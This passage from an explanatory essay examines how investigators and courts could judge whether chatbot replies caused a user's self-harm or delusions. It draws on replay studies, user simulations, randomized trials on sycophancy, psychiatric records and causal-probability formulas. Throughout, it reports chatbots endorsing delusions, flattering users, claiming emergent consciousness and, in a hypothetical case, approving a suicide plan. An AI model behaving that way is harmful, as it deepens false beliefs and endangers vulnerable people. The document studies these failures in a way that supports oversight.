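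Moore and colleagues first call the gap "expected" because they selected harmful conversations, but later suggest that missing parts of the original system may have caused it, and that their test may therefore underestimate how often real chatbots behave this way. Only the second explanation implies an underestimate. They could separate the two by replaying randomly chosen stretches of the same logs, where selection can't create a gap. This would be cheap, since the whole GPT-4o replay, including scoring, cost about $100.

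The same problem arises in an investigation of a single death. An investigator looks at message 3,900 because it was terrible, and if an identical system replies again at that point, the new reply will usually be better. If the company runs Tom's conversation again and gets a helpline number, it has not shown that the original reply was a freak event.

### How much of the earlier conversation matters

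Moore and colleagues also tested the model with more of the conversation. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its answers when given only the stretch, and in 41.1% when given the 350 messages before it as well. They could add these messages only where a conversation had that many, so the two figures come from partly different conversations, and the longer ones may have been harder to answer well. They also estimated that, after allowing for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour, every 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4.

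Nicholls and colleagues avoided the problem of differing conversations by using a single transcript. One researcher spent 116 turns playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. GPT-5.0 went along with this belief, took the name Anima and claimed to be developing a consciousness. The researchers then gave five models all of this conversation, the first 50 turns or none of it, followed by a test message, such as one about Lee stopping his psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the answers for risk from 0 to 3.

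GPT-4o's average risk rose from 0.77 without the conversation to 1.50 with part of it and 2.12 with all of it. When asked about consciousness, it at first denied having any, but after the full conversation it called itself "an emergent mind". Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 instead became safer as the conversation got longer. They often used the relationship with Lee to persuade him to get help, and took responsibility for earlier messages presented as their own.

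*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions (2026)* criticises this study for testing only five models and for using a conversation in which the person playing Lee adapted to the replies. The adaptation matters little for the comparison, because all five models then received the same finished text. A more important limitation is that the conversation was invented and contained unmistakable signs of illness, which may have alerted the safer models. In the real logs, GPT-5.4 got worse with more context, perhaps because the warning signs were scattered among hundreds of messages about other things.

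GPT-4o's risk nearly triples with a long delusional history, so it should look much safer when it gets at most 20 messages. Of all the differences between the rerun and the original conversations, the missing history is therefore the best-supported explanation for the gap described in the previous section.

In Tom's case, the investigator needs the exact text that the model received before it wrote message 3,900, including any notes from memory. The investigator can also use that text to test whether an earlier reply contributed. Suppose that in message 3,620 the chatbot called Tom's despair "a kind of clarity", and that this message was still in the model's input. The investigator replaces it with a neutral reply, leaves everything else unchanged and runs message 3,899 again many times. If the chatbot approves of the plan in 15% of runs with the original text and in 4% with the changed text,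 message 3,620 made the approval more likely.

The test measures only the influence message 3,620 had as part of the model's input. Tom also read that message, and without it he might have written something different in the 279 messages that followed. The test keeps his messages as they were, so it leaves out any effect the message had on him.

### The website and the programming interface

Researchers usually reach a model through its API, which lets their own software send it text. Most users type into a website or an app, where the company may add a system prompt, memory, filters and rules that send some messages to a different model. A replay through the API may leave all of this out.

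*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT website with the API, using GPT-4o and GPT-5. A third model played a user with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or strange scientific ideas. Research assistants copied its messages into the website by hand, and the team ran the same scenarios through the API. Each of the 56 conversations lasted 20 turns.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often as through the API. For GPT-5, the difference was small and went the other way. OpenAI describes the tested API versions as the models behind the website, so a company's statement that two systems match is not enough to ensure a faithful replay. But each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, and the role-played user reacted to each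 reply, so an early difference could grow over the 20 turns.

Newer chatbots show a different pattern. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four of them posts in which people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Across four forms of sycophancy, such as softening deserved criticism, ChatGPT was sycophantic in 81.6% of cases on the website and 63.6% through the API. Claude and Gemini were also more sycophantic on their websites, while DeepSeek was less so. The study used single questions about everyday conflicts, so its results may not carry over to long conversations with someone in crisis.

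An investigator therefore can't correct an API replay by adding or subtracting a standard amount. The comparison by Kirgis and colleagues also makes it less likely that the *DelusionEval* gap arose because the rerun lacked the website's extra layers. If GPT-4o behaves better on the website, the rerun should have looked worse than the original conversations, but it looked better. However, OpenAI may have added protections to the website after the 18 people used it.

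The API can also change. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with an earlier test of the same 14 scenarios from August. In August, the model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. In October, under the same model name, the ratio was roughly reversed. Someone who replayed an August conversation in October would have concluded that the harmful replies were very unlikely.

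### Running the same message many times

Even with the right model and the right text, a single rerun gives only one of many possible replies. Klem and Peters sent each question to each website three times. For three of their four forms of sycophancy, all three replies got the same label in only 75.8% of cases. Their overall comparisons barely changed from one round to the next, because differences between single replies average out over 1,000 questions, but an investigation of one reply can't rely on that averaging.

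Moore et al. and Nicholls et al. collected one answer per message, which is reasonable when the aim is to compare models. As a check, Nicholls et al. ran two of their tests five more times. Claude Opus 4.5 took the same position every time. Grok 4.1 Fast, given a veiled message about suicide, affirmed the idea in four of the five runs and hedged in the other.

An investigator of Tom's death should run message 3,899 hundreds of times. If the chatbot approves of the plan in 30 of 200 runs, the estimate is 15%, and the true rate is probably between 10% and 20%. A few runs can easily mislead. A model that approves of such plans 14% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of producing 20 safe replies in a row, so a company could get that result and wrongly announce that its chatbot doesn't approve of them.

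A rate of 15% would mean that the system regularly gave this approval, and that the developer could have found the problem by testing. A rate of one in 100,000 would make it much harder to argue that the developer should have found it. Neither rate changes whether Tom received the approval or how it affected him.

If the approval never comes up in thousands of runs, the most likely explanation is that the rerun differs from the system Tom used. An investigator can check for this beforehand by picking a few hundred of Tom's messages at random, running them again and comparing the new replies with the logged ones. If the new replies are consistently cooler or more cautious, the rerun is missing something, and the investigator can't trust the approval rate for message 3,900 either.

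### Keeping the random picks the same

Suppose the family alleges that the system prompt should have contained a strict rule about suicide. Running message 3,899 many times with the rule added shows how often the chatbot would still approve. A court might ask more narrowly whether Tom would have received the approval on that night, with the rule in place and the same random draws. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, stress the difference between what a changed system tends to do and what it would have done on one occasion.

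Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a method for the second question. Their software picks each word, or piece of a word, by the rule

next word = the word w with the largest value of log p(w) + u(w)

where p(w) is the probability that the model gives to the word and u(w) is a random number, drawn afresh for each word at each step. The random numbers follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, which makes every word come up exactly as often as its probability requires. To find out what would have happened, the researchers change the text, let the model compute new probabilities and use the old random numbers again. If word A had a probability of 60% against 40% for word B and won, it also wins when its probability rises to 70%.

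One experiment used a short story about a sea captain called Lyra, who loses everything. Changing her name to Maeve while keeping the same random numbers produced a story that began the same way but ended with the captain reunited with a lost love. A trivial change can therefore alter the rest of a text even when the random numbers stay the same.

Using the method on Tom's log would require the state of the random number generator at each step, which the company would have had to store at the time. Starting the generator from the same seed isn't enough if the changed text has a different length, because the random numbers are then used for different words. Ravfogel and colleagues instead work backwards from the text to random numbers that could have produced it. This requires access to the model's probabilities, and it yields many possible sets.

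The larger difficulty is that the answer depends on how the software makes its picks. Tom's reply can be treated as a single pick, with a 15% chance of approval under the actual prompt and 5% under the stricter one. With the rule above, a third of the random draws that led to the approval would still have led to it under the stricter prompt, so the chance that the stricter prompt would have prevented the approval is 67%. Other software might make an unrelated draw whenever the prompt changes. The approval would then come up again only 5% of the time, and the chance of prevention would be 95%. Both kinds of software approve at the same rates under each prompt, so no number of reruns can distinguish them.

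*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents (2025)* points out that the rule above always makes the original word more likely to come up again. This assumption helps a company argue that a better prompt would have changed nothing. Chatzi and colleagues have tested their method only on two small models, not on a commercial chatbot. Repeated sampling is more useful for most investigations, since it matters little whether Tom would have received the same approval word for word.

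### What replay can't estimate

Write H for the conversation up to and including message 3,899. The chance that Tom dies that week is

P(death | H) = Σᵣ P(reply r | H) × P(death | H, reply r)

where the sum runs over all the replies the chatbot might write. The first factor is a fact about the chatbot, and replay can estimate it. The second is a fact about Tom, and no rerun of the chatbot contains any information about it.

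Sorting the possible replies into three kinds and comparing the old model with a safer one shows how much depends on the second factor. All the numbers are invented.

| Reply to message 3,899 | Old model | Safer model | Tom's risk, if replies affect him | Tom's risk, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of the plan | 15% | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Changes the subject | 25% | 19% | 6% | 5% |
| Urges him to get help | 60% | 80% | 2% | 5% |

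If replies affect Tom, his risk with the old model is 0.15 × 20% + 0.25 × 6% + 0.60 × 2% = 5.7%. With the safer model it is 2.9%, so changing the model would have halved his risk. If replies don't affect him, his risk is 5% with either model. A replay can provide only the first two columns of percentages, which are the same in both cases.

Replay does help make the comparison realistic. Tom received the approval, so in the case where replies matter, his risk was 20%. If the old model had written one of its other replies instead, his risk would have been about 3%, the average of 6% and 2% weighted by how often the model writes each kind. This is fairer than comparing the approval with an ideal reply that the model would hardly ever have written.

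Rerunning the conversation gets harder when an investigator wants to change more than one reply. Suppose that in message 3,701 Tom asked whether his sister would be better off without him, the chatbot agreed, and he wrote back, "I knew you'd understand." In the rerun, a safer model tells him that she would not be better off and asks if he is alone tonight. Tom's next message in the log no longer makes sense as a reply. If the investigator feeds it to the model anyway, the model has to continue a conversation that no one would have had.

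Moore and colleagues avoid this by returning to the original transcript after every answer. As a result, the model under test always continues from the old chatbot's replies. They acknowledge that a model may never reach such a point in a conversation of its own. A safer model might look worse in the replay than it is, because the earlier delusional replies influence its answers. It might also look better, if it detects a fully developed delusion but would have missed the small steps towards it. One-turn replay therefore can't show whether Tom would have been better off with a more careful chatbot from message 1 onwards.

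For that, an investigator would need a full-conversation replay, which keeps each new reply and continues from there. The probability of any particular conversation is then the product of the probabilities of each reply and each message from Tom, given everything before it. The safer model provides the probabilities for the replies, but because Tom is dead, the probabilities for his messages have to come from something else.

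### Simulated users

The usual substitute for the user is another language model instructed to play that role. Archiwaranguprok (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, started from 18 reported cases of severe harm, including suicides and a homicide, and generated 2,160 scenarios with 157,054 turns of conversation. Simulations on this scale can reveal dangers that a developer should fix, but they are much weaker evidence about what one real person would have done.

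In one conversation from the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the simulated user finally took ChatGPT's advice and reported calling a crisis line. It kept sending messages as it reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital. Investigators who relied on a simulated Tom like this one would conclude that advice to call a helpline nearly always works.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks (2026)* compares 451 real people with 31 simulated users more systematically, on the same practical tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and lacked realistic frustration. It is hard to tell which side this would favour in Tom's case. An overly cooperative simulated Tom might accept help more readily than the real one, which would exaggerate the benefit of a safer reply. He might also go along more readily with a chatbot that approves of his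 plan, which would exaggerate the harm.

*SimulatorArena (2025)* is more favourable, finding that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. Both results can be true, because a simulated user may be good enough to rank assistants without predicting what any one person will write. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior (2026)*, which simulates psychiatric patients, warns that its simulated users are not "empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients". *SimAI (2026)*, which builds its simulated psychiatric patients from psychological models, also cautions that its safety findings depend on whether the simulator is valid.

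A simulated Tom could be validated by building him from the first 3,000 messages and comparing his behaviour with the real Tom's over the next 900. The comparison would check whether he mentions suicide about as often and is as likely to return to the divorce after the chatbot changes the subject. Asking clinicians whether his messages seem realistic is a weaker test because, as *VERA-MH (2026)* points out, it isn't clear what they should compare such conversations with, since people write to chatbots differently from how they talk in therapy.

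Even if the simulated Tom had passed this test, it would show only that he reacts as the real Tom did to the kinds of replies Tom received. The investigation depends on how Tom would have reacted to replies he rarely or never received, such as firm disagreement. To test that, researchers would need many real users who had been randomly assigned a firm or an agreeable chatbot, and would have to check whether simulated versions of these users changed in the same way as the real ones. Because a simulated user only writes messages, estimating the risk of death would also require finding out how often real people who write such messages go on to harm themselves.

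## Do a chatbot's replies change what people believe and do?

Researchers have randomly assigned thousands of people to agreeable, neutral or critical chatbots, and have paid others to give up chatbots for two weeks. Such experiments are the best evidence on general causation because random assignment controls for confounding. It spreads lonely and depressed people roughly evenly across the groups, so a later difference between the groups comes from the treatment or from chance. The experiments have measured opinions, moods and loneliness, but not suicide, psychosis or violence.

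### One agreeable conversation

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people in the United States to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and the rest got one that disapproved. Afterwards, those with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" than the others did on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship (0.22 to 0.75).

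In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a quarrel and read a single reply about it. The effects were one and a half to three times as large as in the live conversations, perhaps because people have firmer views about quarrels they have actually had. Experiments with imagined situations may therefore overstate how much a chatbot can sway someone about their own life. It made no detectable difference whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or whether people thought a human had written it.

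Most of these outcomes are intentions. The study's nearest measure of behaviour is what people wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Half of those who had received agreeable replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so we can't tell from their results whether agreement made people more self-righteous or disapproval made them more contrite. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues included one in an experiment with 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no less likely to consider that person's perspective, than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did. The two teams measured different things, so their results are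 compatible, but disapproval may well account for part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found. In Tom's case, the approval in message 3,900 might look much more harmful compared with a firm challenge than compared with a change of subject.

### Weeks of conversation

In their longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but was slightly less satisfied with real-life social contact, rating it 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. The sycophantic group also became almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family.

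*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared five versions of a chatbot with different levels of friendliness. The researchers altered the internal calculations of Llama, a model from Meta, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The friendliest versions simulated emotions, claimed to have lived experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version about either emotional matters or politics, for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks.

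They then combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being into one score for emotional health. The chatbot's friendliness made no difference (0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05). People who discussed emotional matters scored 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics (0.01 to 0.11). But the emotional group scored no worse than 1,506 other people who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the politics group scored slightly better. Talking about emotions may therefore have failed to help rather than caused harm, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of conversations.

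The friendlier versions did raise people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and their belief that AI systems are conscious by 5 points. That belief did not change detectably in people who had only one conversation. It grew steadily with the chatbot's friendliness, but sadness peaked at moderate friendliness, so an investigator can't assume that a friendlier chatbot always has a stronger effect.

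The finding about consciousness is relevant to psychosis. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports from people who linked mental health problems to chatbots. Of the 102 reports that described delusions, 47 involved a belief that AI is conscious, the most common theme. The 5-point shift on a questionnaire shows that a chatbot's manner can move ordinary people towards this belief, though a shift of that size is much less serious than a delusion.

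Kirk and colleagues also identified people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependence. They express the effect as a "number needed to harm":

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a friendly version rather than a cold one. Among people who also talked about emotions, it was one more for every 11. The researchers derived the pattern from trends in each person's ratings, so it isn't a diagnosis, and some people will have shown it by chance. But that should happen about equally often in all groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

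### Two weeks without a chatbot

The newest trial tested the effect of not using a chatbot at all. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked the assistants' websites in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also met more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being.

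About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so it had probably not been replacing a friend. Some wrote that they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) suggests a similar mechanism among people who use chatbots for company. Sustained use predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. But these people may have turned to a companion because they were already withdrawing.

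The trial by Zhao and colleagues has weaknesses of its own. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. The researchers adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers. They also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of those most attached to it. If chatbots caused loneliness in proportion to use, the heaviest daily users should have gained most from stopping, but they didn't, although people with older accounts did gain more.

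By contrast, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness or social health. The 183 participants either chatted with the companion or played word games every day for 21 days, and the word games were more habit-forming.

### A chatbot that treats depression

Researchers at Dartmouth College built a chatbot called Therabot and trained it on simulated therapy sessions. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), they tested it on adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating, giving 106 of them access and putting 104 on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group and by 2.63 points in the waiting-list group. All three kinds of symptoms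 improved more with Therabot.

Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives the benefit as an average 51% reduction in depressive symptoms. That figure is the change in people who used Therabot, but symptoms also fell in the waiting-list group, by more than two fifths as much. The 3.5-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of what Therabot added. Even that may be too high, because people on a waiting list know they are not being treated, while the Therabot group got daily prompts and attention. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau call for a future trial that also gives the comparison group something to do, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*.

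Staff also monitored the conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether an unsupervised general chatbot would help the same people.

Still, if Therabot's replies relieved depression, a company sued over harm can hardly argue that a chatbot's text can't affect a depressed person. It doesn't follow that replies approving of despair would worsen depression as much as Therabot's replies relieved it.

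### How a rational person could spiral

No trial has tested whether sycophancy can lead someone into a delusion. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to study whether a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear could make even an ideal Bayesian confident of something false. An ideal Bayesian is someone who changes their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires when new evidence arrives.

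One of their examples is a woman who starts out believing there is a 50% chance that vaccines are dangerous. They are in fact safe. In each round she states an opinion, choosing "dangerous" with a probability equal to her current belief. The chatbot looks at two news items and tells her about one. Each item has a 40% chance of making vaccines look dangerous if they are safe, and a 60% chance if they are dangerous. She knows these figures but assumes that the chatbot picks an item at random and reports it truthfully.

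Suppose she hears about an alarming item. Her new belief that vaccines are dangerous is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60

After another alarming item, her confidence in the falsehood rises to (0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), or about 0.69. Every alarming item multiplies the odds by 1.5, and every reassuring one divides them by 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of it once she has heard 12 more alarming items than reassuring ones.

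With an impartial chatbot this almost never happens, since only 40% of the items she hears are alarming. Suppose instead that the chatbot never lies but always picks whichever of two items better fits the opinion she has just stated. If she says "dangerous", it offers an alarming item unless both are reassuring, so she hears one 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she says "safe", she hears one only when both are alarming, which is 16% of the time (0.4²). Her chance of hearing something alarming therefore depends on what she already believes. The figures below follow from the model's settings, and both sycophantic chatbots in the table flatter her in every round.

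| Her belief that vaccines are dangerous | Chance that the next item is alarming: impartial chatbot | Truthful but sycophantic chatbot | Sycophantic chatbot that makes things up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 21% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| 80% | 40% | 54% | 80% |
| 95% | 40% | 62% | 95% |

When her belief is at 50%, the truthful sycophant is no worse than the impartial chatbot. But if a few alarming items happen to come early and raise her belief above about 71%, the next item will more likely than not raise it further, even though every item is true. If reassuring items come early, the same process makes her more confident of the truth. The chatbot reinforces whichever view she leans toward, without any aim of deceiving her.

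Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot could make things up and flattered the user in every round, half the simulated users became 99% sure of the falsehood. Even flattery in one round in ten raised the rate above that for an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true information lowered the rate, as did warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but neither brought it down to the impartial chatbot's level. Warned users were safest when the chatbot was extremely sycophantic, because they could then tell that its replies only echoed them.

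The model proves that a spiral doesn't require stupidity, mental illness or false statements. This refutes the argument that only somebody already deluded could have been taken in, and it means that checking a chatbot's replies for factual errors isn't enough to clear the chatbot. The model can't prove that Allan Brooks or anyone else went through this process. The woman in it has no friends to ask, no other source of news and no option to stop, and the researchers chose the 40% and 60% figures arbitrarily.

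Chandra and colleagues also describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist sycophancy. This claim is too strong, because a stubborn person who ignores everything a chatbot writes is less rational than the woman in the model but safer from sycophancy. But her mistaken trust in the chatbot is realistic. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair", and in one experiment people who thought their adviser was objective were swayed more.

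### Patients' records

Hospital records contain severe cases that experiments lack, but the patients were not randomly assigned to use chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients' records for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The words appeared in the notes of 126 patients, and two researchers judged that chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 of them. Eleven of these cases mainly concerned delusions, and six concerned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms or for company.

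Dividing 38 by 54,000 does not give the risk of harm, because nobody routinely asked patients about chatbots and many users, harmed or not, will be missing from the count. Staff are also more likely to record that a chatbot reinforced a patient's delusion than that it helped with a job application. The number of worrying notes rose over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the research group, attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff. He thinks the true number of cases is much higher. The researchers also state that the study doesn't demonstrate a direct causal relationship.

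*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes 73 patients with psychosis at Vanderbilt University Medical Center whose notes from December 2022 to April 2026 mentioned AI. The researchers rated 28 of them as having "AI psychosis", a descriptive term rather than an established diagnosis. In 18 of the 28, they judged that the chatbot had mainly amplified the illness, usually by reinforcing distorted ideas the patient already had. If they were right, the chatbot was a contributing cause in those cases. But they relied on clinicians' notes, which can't show how the illness would have developed without a chatbot.

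Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, a larger share than among the other patients. This may be because chatbots are especially dangerous at that stage. It may also be because people in a first episode tend to be young and may use chatbots more, or because doctors question them more thoroughly about what led up to the episode.

The Vanderbilt researchers also note that most of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a particularly sycophantic model. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4o contributed to them. More than half of the period they searched fell after the release, so we would expect most of the cases to fall there even if the model had made no difference. Chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem also grew over those years.

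Another 28 of the 73 patients had delusions about AI but no record of having talked to an AI. As Mehta and colleagues point out, television and radio have long shaped what people's delusions are about without necessarily causing them. A patient who believes that ChatGPT is sending him secret messages might have believed the same of the radio in 1960. The strongest evidence that a chatbot contributed therefore comes from cases in which its replies elaborated a belief, and establishing that usually requires the conversation log. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that the existing evidence can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do.

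### Small average effects and rare disasters

The trials that provide good causal evidence studied people and conversations very different from those in the lawsuits. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues spent at most about three and a half hours with the chatbot over four weeks, under continuous monitoring, while Adam Raine's parents allege that he was having more than 300 chats a day. Ibrahim and colleagues cleared the chatbot's memory after every conversation, but GPT-4o became riskier in replayed conversations when it had a long delusional history.

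An average effect also doesn't show how harm is distributed. The difference of 0.06 standard deviations between emotional and political conversations could mean that everyone in the emotional group did very slightly worse, or that one person in 50 was severely harmed, doing worse by three standard deviations, while the other 49 were unaffected.

The trials are also too small to detect rare events. If 1,000 people use a chatbot and none has a breakdown, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, which would mean 300,000 breakdowns among 100 million users. Or suppose one person in 100,000 normally dies in a certain way each month, and an approving chatbot doubles that risk. A month-long trial would need about 2.4 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase. The small effects found so far therefore don't show whether chatbots cause many deaths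 or none.

Researchers could use far fewer participants if they recruited only people at high risk, such as those with emerging delusions. But half of them would have to talk to a chatbot that endorsed their delusions, which Mehta and colleagues consider unethical. Researchers could ethically test a chatbot designed to be safer than the ones patients already use, as long as clinicians supervised the trial. That would show whether the safer design helps, though supervised patients may respond differently from people using a chatbot alone.

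UCSF's *“You’re not crazy,” the chatbot reassured the young woman* (2026) announced a study with Stanford University that will compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. The dates in both could show whether a patient stopped sleeping or taking medication before or after the chatbot began to endorse a delusion.

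## How likely is it that this person would have come to harm anyway?

Suppose a large study found that 3 in 10,000 people who use chatbots heavily come to a certain kind of harm each year, compared with 2 in 10,000 similar people who don't use them. Tom used a chatbot heavily and came to that harm. We can't tell from the study what would have happened to him without the chatbot, but the results limit how confident anyone can be that it did or didn't contribute.

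### From a group to one person

Epidemiologists, who study disease in whole populations, compare two such risks by dividing one by the other:

relative risk (RR) = risk with the exposure / risk without it

Here the relative risk is 1.5. The excess fraction is the share of the harms in the exposed group that goes beyond what we would expect without the exposure:

excess fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

For a relative risk of 1.5, this is one third. Of every three harms among heavy users, we would have expected two anyway.

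When the relative risk is exactly 2, the excess fraction is one half. Plaintiffs in civil cases normally have to show that a claim is more likely true than not, so some American courts have reasoned that a relative risk above 2 is enough to let a jury find that the exposure caused a particular person's disease. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) describe this reasoning in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, part of a manual on scientific evidence for US judges. They attach many conditions, including that the person must resemble the people in the study, and add that epidemiologists don't study what caused one person's illness. The manual's 1994 edition was blunter and called a relative risk above 2.0 "the threshold", according to Schachtman Law, a defence lawyer's blog.

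Some courts have also drawn the opposite conclusion when the relative risk is below 2. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a suit against a drug company, Judge Kozinski argued that such a figure makes it less likely than not that the drug caused the plaintiff's injury. A few courts won't admit the evidence unless the relative risk exceeds 2. In *Differential Etiology* (2021), Sanders, Faigman and colleagues object that the relative risk sets only a lower limit on the probability that the exposure caused the harm.

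### The probability of necessity

The quantity the courts want is the probability of necessity (PN), which is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both occurred. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, worked out how far group data can pin it down. If p₁ is the risk with the exposure, p₀ is the risk without it, and there is no confounding, then

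max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

With risks of 3 and 2 in 10,000, the lower bound is (3 − 2) / 3, or one third. The upper bound is 0.0003 / 0.0003, or 1. The chatbot could therefore have been necessary for between a third and all of the harms among heavy users.

The range is so wide because the study doesn't identify who would have come to harm without chatbots. For example, if three of 10,000 heavy users came to harm, and two of the 10,000 would have without chatbots, those two aren't necessarily among the three.

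| How many people the chatbot kept safe | Harmed, and would have been anyway | Harmed only because of the chatbot | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

All three rows fit the study equally well, so a relative risk below 2 does not show that the exposure was unnecessary in a given case. Without confounding, a relative risk above 2 guarantees that the probability of necessity (PN) is above one half.

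Even an exposure that protects people on average can be the likely cause of a particular harm. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) gives a made-up example with two kinds of people. The exposure raises the risk of harm from 10% to 40% for one kind and lowers it from 80% to 10% for the other. Among 100 people of each kind, 50 come to harm with the exposure and 90 without it. But at least 30 of those 50 would have avoided harm without the exposure, so PN is at least 60%.

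Tian and Pearl also show that if the exposure never prevents the harm in anyone, an assumption called monotonicity, then only the first row of the table is possible and PN equals the excess fraction, in this case one third. So a company that argues from a relative risk of 1.5 that its chatbot probably made no difference has to maintain that the chatbot hardly ever prevented the harm.

Monotonicity is hard to believe when the comparison is with no chatbot, since Therabot relieved depression and some Danish patients seemed to benefit from chatbots. It is more plausible when the comparison is between a reply that approves of a suicide plan and one that urges the user to get help. Even then there could be exceptions, such as a user who stops talking to anyone after receiving another helpline number.

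### When people in crisis use chatbots more

So far we have assumed that heavy users and non-users differ only in their use of the chatbot. In the next invented example, they also differ because people in crisis use chatbots more. People in crisis face 21 times the risk of harm that other people face, but the chatbot has no effect on anyone.

| | Heavy users | Harms among them | Non-users | Harms among them |
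|---|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 40,000 | 84 | 10,000 | 21 |
| Not in crisis | 160,000 | 16 | 190,000 | 19 |
| Everyone | 200,000 | 100 | 200,000 | 40 |

The chatbot caused none of the harm in this table. In the other rows, chatbot users and non-users have the same risk, which is 21 in 10,000 for people in crisis and 1 in 10,000 for everyone else. But the bottom row gives a relative risk of 2.5 and an excess fraction of 60%, so a court that looked only at that row would wrongly conclude that the chatbot probably caused any given harm.

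Under monotonicity, Tian and Pearl can correct for this:

PN = excess fraction + (p₀ − q) / s

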